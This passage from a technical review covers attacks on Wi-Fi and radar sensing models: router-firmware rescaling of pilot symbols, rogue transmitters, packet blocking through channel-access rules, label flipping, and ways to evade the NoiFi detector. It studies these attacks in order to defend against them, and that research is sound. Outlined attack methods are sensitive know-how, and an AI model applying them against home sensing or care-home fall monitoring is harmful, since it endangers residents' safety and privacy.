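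Researchers should report clean accuracy alongside every robust accuracy, separately for each architecture and with the spread over repeated training runs. They should also state whether the test set contains people and rooms from the training data, and whether the attack success rate includes recordings that the model already mislabelled. For a certificate, they should give the noise level, number of copies, failure probability and abstention rate. They should plot certified accuracy on the same PSR curve as the attacks, even if it drops to zero far below the budgets of interest.

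## Threats that robust training does not cover

Adversarial training protects a model against small changes to recordings like those in its training set, provided that the training labels are correct. Outside the laboratory, an attacker may transmit a stronger perturbation than the training allowed for, or block packets instead of altering them. The owner may move the router, so that new recordings no longer resemble the training set, and some of the training labels may be wrong.

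### Attacks through the air

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker altered measurements the receiver had already made. *Practical Adversarial Attack on WiFi Sensing Through Unnoticeable Communication Packet Perturbation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that changes only what the transmitter sends. The attacker takes over a router's firmware and rescales the pilot symbols, the known sequence from which the receiver calculates CSI. In tests with 35 volunteers in an apartment, in an office and on a balcony, the attack produced the attacker's chosen label 90.47% of the time in activity recognition and 83.83% of the time in user authentication. Packet loss rose only from 14.24% to 16.23%, so users would hardly notice.

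The digital version of the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time on activity recognition and 98.63% on authentication. Sending the perturbation through the air therefore lowered the success rate by only about 10 to 15 percentage points, much less than Gopalakrishnan and Hailes's simulated physical constraints did. Those constraints make neighbouring subcarriers change together, as they do when a body moves. They do not apply to a router that rewrites its own pilot symbols, because it can scale each of its 52 subcarriers separately.

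Li and colleagues did not attack an adversarially trained model, and nobody else appears to have tested one against their attack. There is some reason to expect that such a model would do better. They limited the perturbation to 5% of the signal's norm, or a PSR of 0.0025, which is a quarter of the power at which Gopalakrishnan and Hailes retrained their networks. The attacker can also only multiply CSI values, which leaves far fewer options than a digital attacker has.

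Preprocessing might stop the simplest version of the attack without any retraining. Suppose the router multiplies subcarrier k by the same factor αₖ in every packet. If the system standardises each subcarrier within each recording, using the recording's own mean μ and standard deviation σ, the factor cancels:

(αₖx − αₖμ) / (αₖσ) = (x − μ) / σ

An attacker who knew this could change the factors from packet to packet. The cancellation also fails if the system takes μ and σ from the training set.

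The attack depends heavily on knowing the victim's model. The attacker could force a chosen activity label 66% of the time when their training data came from different people, and 49% of the time when the victim used a different convolutional network. The rate fell to 27% against a recurrent network and 20% against a transformer. With six activities, random guessing would produce any given label about 17% of the time, so the attacker had lost most of their control over the label, but may still have made the recogniser useless.

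*Security Analysis of WiFi-based Sensing Systems* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes WiIntruder, an attack in which a separate transmitter in the room adds its own signal to the legitimate one, so the attacker does not need to compromise the router. A single perturbation lowered accuracy by 79.6% in activity recognition, 65.2% in breathing monitoring, 68.3% in user authentication and 78.4% in indoor localisation. The journal version (Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports an average decrease of 72.9% for attacks without access to the victim's model.

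The experimental set-up lists seven existing sensing models and no adversarially trained versions, so these figures provide little evidence about robust training. WiIntruder does rule out the shortcut of recording the attacker's perturbation and retraining on it, because the attacker generates many variants and switches between them at random. In a preliminary test, the variants were more than ten times as spread out as repeated transmissions of the original perturbation.

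GRAW, a remote attack by Kim and colleagues, alters the router's training field without knowledge of the recogniser, its input length or its sampling rate. It reduced the accuracy of every undefended activity recogniser in the study to chance. Against an adversarially trained recogniser on one dataset, it still succeeded more often than two other remote attacks.

That result ranks the attacks but does not show that adversarial training is useless. The ranking depends on the defence. When the recogniser instead filtered its input with principal component analysis, which keeps only the main patterns of variation in the data, GRAW lost more of its effect and another attack did best. Over-the-air tests of a defence should therefore use several attacks.

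GRAW also uses far more power than the digital attacks that robust training usually covers. In live tests at a PSR of −4 dB, it lowered accuracy by more than half while 99.7% of packets still arrived correctly. That PSR is a power ratio of 0.4, which is 40 times the budget at which Gopalakrishnan and Hailes retrained their networks, although the comparison is approximate because Kim and colleagues average amplitude ratios. The live tests show that an attacker can distort the CSI severely without breaking the data connection, so the need to maintain normal communication only loosely limits the perturbation.

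The damage also varied by activity. At −3 dB, one recogniser's accuracy on falls dropped almost to zero, while its accuracy on running dropped much less. Averaging over activities would hide the failure to recognise falls, which matters most in a home for elderly people. However, GRAW is a privacy tool, so the adversarially trained model here belongs to the snooper, and making it more robust would reduce residents' privacy.

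Some attacks do not add a perturbation. Liu, He and colleagues, in *Time to Think the Security of WiFi-based Behavior Recognition Systems*, exploit the rule that a Wi-Fi device must wait while another is transmitting on its channel. Short bursts from the attacker silence the victim's transmitter, so the recording loses packets. In tests with 17 volunteers and four recognition systems, the untargeted attack caused a wrong label about 80% of the time, and the targeted attack produced the attacker's chosen wrong label about 60% of the time. The untargeted attack needs no knowledge of the recognition system, and an ordinary network card costing about $20 can carry it out.

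A limit on perturbation size is a poor way to describe an attack that blocks packets. A two-second recording at 100 packets per second has 200 rows. If the attacker blocks ten packets and the system simply closes the gap, every later row shifts ten places earlier, and almost all the values after the gap change. Training on recordings with missing packets would be a more natural defence than training on PGD examples. Those recordings would need to include gaps chosen to do harm as well as random ones, because the attacker uses a search algorithm to choose which packets to block.

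### Changes of room, position or person

A sensing model can fail just as badly with no attacker present. When Yin and colleagues trained their sign-language recogniser on recordings from a home, it labelled only 9% of laboratory recordings correctly, which is well above chance but no more useful in practice than guessing.

Moving a router by a few centimetres can change the data much more than the perturbations used in adversarial training. Suppose the fixed paths in a room add up to an arrow of length 1, and a moving hand contributes an arrow of length 0.2. As the hand's arrow turns through an angle θ, the measured amplitude is roughly

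1 + 0.2 · cos θ

If the new position makes the hand's path 3 centimetres longer, which is half a wavelength at 5 GHz, the same gesture gives

1 − 0.2 · cos θ

The difference, 0.4 · cos θ, has an average power of 0.08 over a full turn, while the original signal has a power of 1.02. The PSR is about 0.078, or 78 times the PSR Yin and colleagues used in their mildest adversarial training. If the system removes the constant part of the signal, the ratio rises to 4 because the gesture signal that remains is inverted.

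Adversarial training keeps a model's predictions stable in a small region around each training recording. A recording from a new position lies far outside these regions, where training does not constrain the prediction. A certificate from randomised smoothing does not help either, because it guarantees only that the label stays the same near a given input. If the model mislabels a sign in a new room, smoothing can certify the wrong label.

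How much accuracy a model loses depends on what its training data cover. In *Securing Contrastive mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition against Adversarial Label Flipping*, Singha, Bi and colleagues trained a radar model to recognise six hand gestures, such as pushing and turning clockwise. They used data from a bedroom, a laboratory and two offices for training, and data from a living room for testing. The model labelled 97.92% of gestures correctly when the user was roughly in front of the radar, but accuracy fell to 67.75% when ten users stood 45 or 60 degrees to one side.

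The model's heatmaps plot distance against angle, so when a person steps to one side, the whole gesture moves into different cells. Each of those cells changes by the full strength of the reflection, which exceeds any small per-cell limit used in adversarial training. Data from more positions would address the problem directly. The training method can also help, since a model with the same kind of network but an ordinary loss scored only 59.83% at these angles.

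No published study appears to have measured how adversarial training affects a sensing model's accuracy in a new room. The closest evidence is the radar study by Czerkawski and colleagues, in which adversarial training made one of the two networks tested much more sensitive to small shifts in time. Developers therefore can't assume that a robust model will work better in a new home, and it may work worse.

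Shifts in people or environment also make attacks harder. The pilot-symbol attack's success rate fell by about a third when the attacker trained on different people. In the study by Kim and colleagues, perturbations computed with a clear line of sight needed much more power when a wall blocked the path. A home system therefore has some accidental protection from an attacker who has never recorded in that home, although GRAW was much less affected by such shifts.

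### Wrong labels in the training data

Adversarial training assumes that the label y is correct. Suppose somebody labels a recording of a push as "pull". The attack step finds the perturbation that most reduces the network's confidence in "pull", and the weight update then trains the network to output "pull" anyway. Ordinary training fits the wrong label only at that recording, whereas adversarial training fits it throughout a region around the recording. Correctly labelled pushes nearby may outweigh the error, so it isn't obvious which method the error harms more in practice.

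Selective training could worsen the effect of wrong labels. If the network correctly recognises the mislabelled push, its answer is scored as a mistake under GAIRAT. PGD then needs no steps to move the recording away from its wrong label, so the recording gets the highest possible weight. The consistency loss in *SecureSense* is less exposed to wrong labels, because only the clean loss uses the label. No wireless study appears to have tested any of these methods with wrong labels.

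Singha and colleagues studied the threat without adversarial training. Their attacker changes only the labels, not the radar recordings. A dishonest annotator, a data supplier or a company hired to train the model could do this. Wrong labels are harder to notice in radar heatmaps than in photos, because people cannot easily tell a push from a pull in a heatmap. The dataset has 10,650 recordings of 25 volunteers.

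Changing labels at random did the most damage to a model trained with supervised contrastive learning. This method trains on pairs of recordings, moving them closer together in the network's internal representation if their labels match and further apart if they differ. It gave the best accuracy on clean data, 97.92% against 96.43% for ordinary training. With 20% of the labels changed, both models fell to around 70%, and the contrastive model got worse faster as the share of changed labels increased.

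The use of pairs explains why. If an attacker changes 20% of the labels in six equally large classes at random, each label covers 80% correct recordings and 4% from each of the other five classes. The chance that two recordings with the same label really show the same gesture is

0.8² + 5 · 0.04² = 0.648

About 35% of the pairs that the method moves together are therefore wrong. With 40% of the labels changed, the figure is 61%.

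The countermeasure first trains the network for a few epochs without labels, so that similar recordings end up close together. It then compares each recording's label with the most common label among its 250 nearest neighbours. Recordings whose labels match form a trusted set, which the program uses to find more reliable pairs and to train the final classifier. The developer does not need any data already known to be clean.

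With up to 20% of the labels changed, accuracy stayed nearly the same as on clean data. With 40% changed, it was still above 90% for every attack tested. On clean data the method reached 98.78%, slightly better than either undefended model, perhaps because it also drops poor recordings. The gain over the contrastive model is less than one percentage point, so it mainly suggests that the defence does not reduce accuracy.

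When labels were changed at random, the model's accuracy stayed above 90% even with 80% of the labels wrong, because the correct label can still be the most common one. If a recording's neighbours all show the same gesture, 20% of them keep the right label and each of the five wrong labels gets only 16%. An attacker who always changes "push" to "pull" and "pull" to "push" needs to change only half the labels to create a tie. This fits the finding that such fixed swaps hurt the defended model more than random changes did.

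An attacker who knows the rule could relabel a group of similar recordings, such as all of one volunteer's pushes. Most of the neighbours would then agree on the wrong label, and the program would accept it. Singha and colleagues did not test this. A developer could still clean the labels this way before adversarial training, since the two methods address separate problems. They would need to check that cleaning doesn't discard the ambiguous gestures that robust training most needs.

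### Detecting an attack

A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to recognise attacked inputs before anyone acts on the prediction. In June 2026, Shahriar and colleagues presented NoiFi, a detector for Wi-Fi. It relies on computed perturbations working only while their values stay in the right positions.

An autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise from clean recordings, first produces a cleaned version of the input. Subtracting this from the input leaves an estimate of the noise, η. NoiFi then shuffles the values of η at random to make five scrambled copies. It runs η and the copies through all but the last layer of the classifier, which turns each of them into a list of 512 features, F(η). The anomaly score is the average distance between the features of the original noise and those of the copies:

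score = (1/N) · Σᵢ ‖F(η) − F(ηᵢ)‖

where N is the number of copies. Scrambling ordinary noise gives more ordinary noise, so the features hardly change and the score is low. An adversarial perturbation follows the classifier's gradient, and scrambling destroys that alignment. In a linear model with equal weights, an aligned perturbation of the 45,000 values in one of NoiFi's datasets would move the output about 212 times as far as random noise of the same size.

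The main measure of detection is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1. The table gives the results on UT-HAR, a Wi-Fi dataset of seven human activities. "Share detected" is the share of attacked inputs that NoiFi flags while falsely flagging fewer than 1% of benign ones.

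| Attack | AUROC, white-box | Share detected, white-box | AUROC, black-box | Share detected, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.960 | 45% | 0.936 | 45% |
| BIM | 1.000 | 100% | 0.988 | 90% |
| PGD | 1.000 | 99% | 0.991 | 84% |
| Universal perturbation | 1.000 | 100% | 1.000 | 100% |

On a second dataset, recorded with a moving robot arm, almost every AUROC score was close to 1. With a different classifier on the same data, the AUROC fell to 0.929 for BIM and 0.947 for PGD. The whole check takes about 10 milliseconds, which is fast enough for live use.

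The FGSM row shows that a detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many successful attacks. The white-box FGSM attack fooled the classifier on 72 of 100 inputs, and NoiFi flagged 45. Even if all 45 were successful attacks, another 27 succeeded without an alarm. Shahriar and colleagues attribute the lower detection rate to FGSM being a weak attack, but an attacker could choose a weak attack to avoid detection.

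A system that classifies a recording every two seconds makes 43,200 decisions a day, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean 432 false alarms a day. A home user would soon switch the system off unless it combined evidence over time.

The main tests also favour the method, because their benign inputs contain scrambled adversarial noise, which is what NoiFi compares against. In separate tests with BIM, the AUROC was still 0.986 when the benign noise was isolated spikes and 0.979 when it was short bursts. Spikes and bursts resemble interference more closely, but they do not represent a new room, where the autoencoder may fail to reproduce parts of the real signal and the leftover structure could look like an attack.

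### Attacks on the detector

Shahriar and colleagues also tested NoiFi against an attacker who knows how it works. The attacker uses an adaptive version of PGD, designed to cause a wrong label while keeping the anomaly score low. It takes 100 steps, averages its gradients over ten random scramblings and picks the best of ten candidates. The attack fools the classifier less often as more weight is placed on keeping the anomaly score low. NoiFi's AUROC stayed close to 1 throughout, which is much stronger evidence for the defence than the tests with standard attacks.

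The adaptive attack, however, computes the score from the perturbation itself instead of the noise that the autoencoder extracts. An attacker might do better with a perturbation that the autoencoder treats as part of the signal, since little of it would then reach the rest of the detector. Testing this would require taking gradients through the autoencoder as well.

The study also excludes attacks that use only the model's outputs, on the grounds that they are too slow for live sensing. One such attack took 242 milliseconds and 2,500 queries, compared with 80 milliseconds for PGD. That delay would not rule out an attack on a gesture that lasts a second or more. An attacker can also compute a universal perturbation in advance, so the time needed to compute it does not matter.

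NoiFi needs a small set of clean recordings, covering every activity and untouched by any attacker, to train its autoencoder and set its alarm threshold. Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder depends on representative data and may be less reliable when conditions change. Simple frequency filters can replace the autoencoder and need no training, but they score somewhat lower on some attacks, and the threshold must still be set from clean data. The label-cleaning method for radar does not need a clean set of recordings.

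### Combining detection with a robust model

Detection could be a useful addition to adversarial training. An attacker needs a larger perturbation to fool a robust model, and larger perturbations should be easier to detect. If 20% of attacks succeeded against the robust model and the detector caught 90% of those, 2% would get through.

That calculation assumes the detector works as well on a robust model as on an ordinary one, which nobody appears to have tested. NoiFi checks for an unusually strong response in the classifier's own features, and adversarial training is meant to weaken that response, so the two defences could interfere with each other. A developer could avoid this by keeping an ordinary network just for detection, but an attacker would then compute perturbations on the robust network, and these might cause little response in the ordinary one.

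Detection would not cover the other threats either. A model trained on wrong labels gives wrong answers to clean inputs, so the detector has nothing to find. NoiFi may not detect missing packets, because they are not added noise. Li and colleagues suggest looking for unusual phase shifts as a sign of altered pilot symbols, but they did not build such a detector.

The system also needs a way to respond when it flags a recording as suspicious. A door lock can stay shut and require a key. A fall detector has no equally safe option, because if it rejects the recording, it can't determine whether somebody is on the floor. An attacker who only wants to stop the monitoring could trigger these rejections on purpose, so a care home would need a second way to check on the resident, such as a call or a visit.
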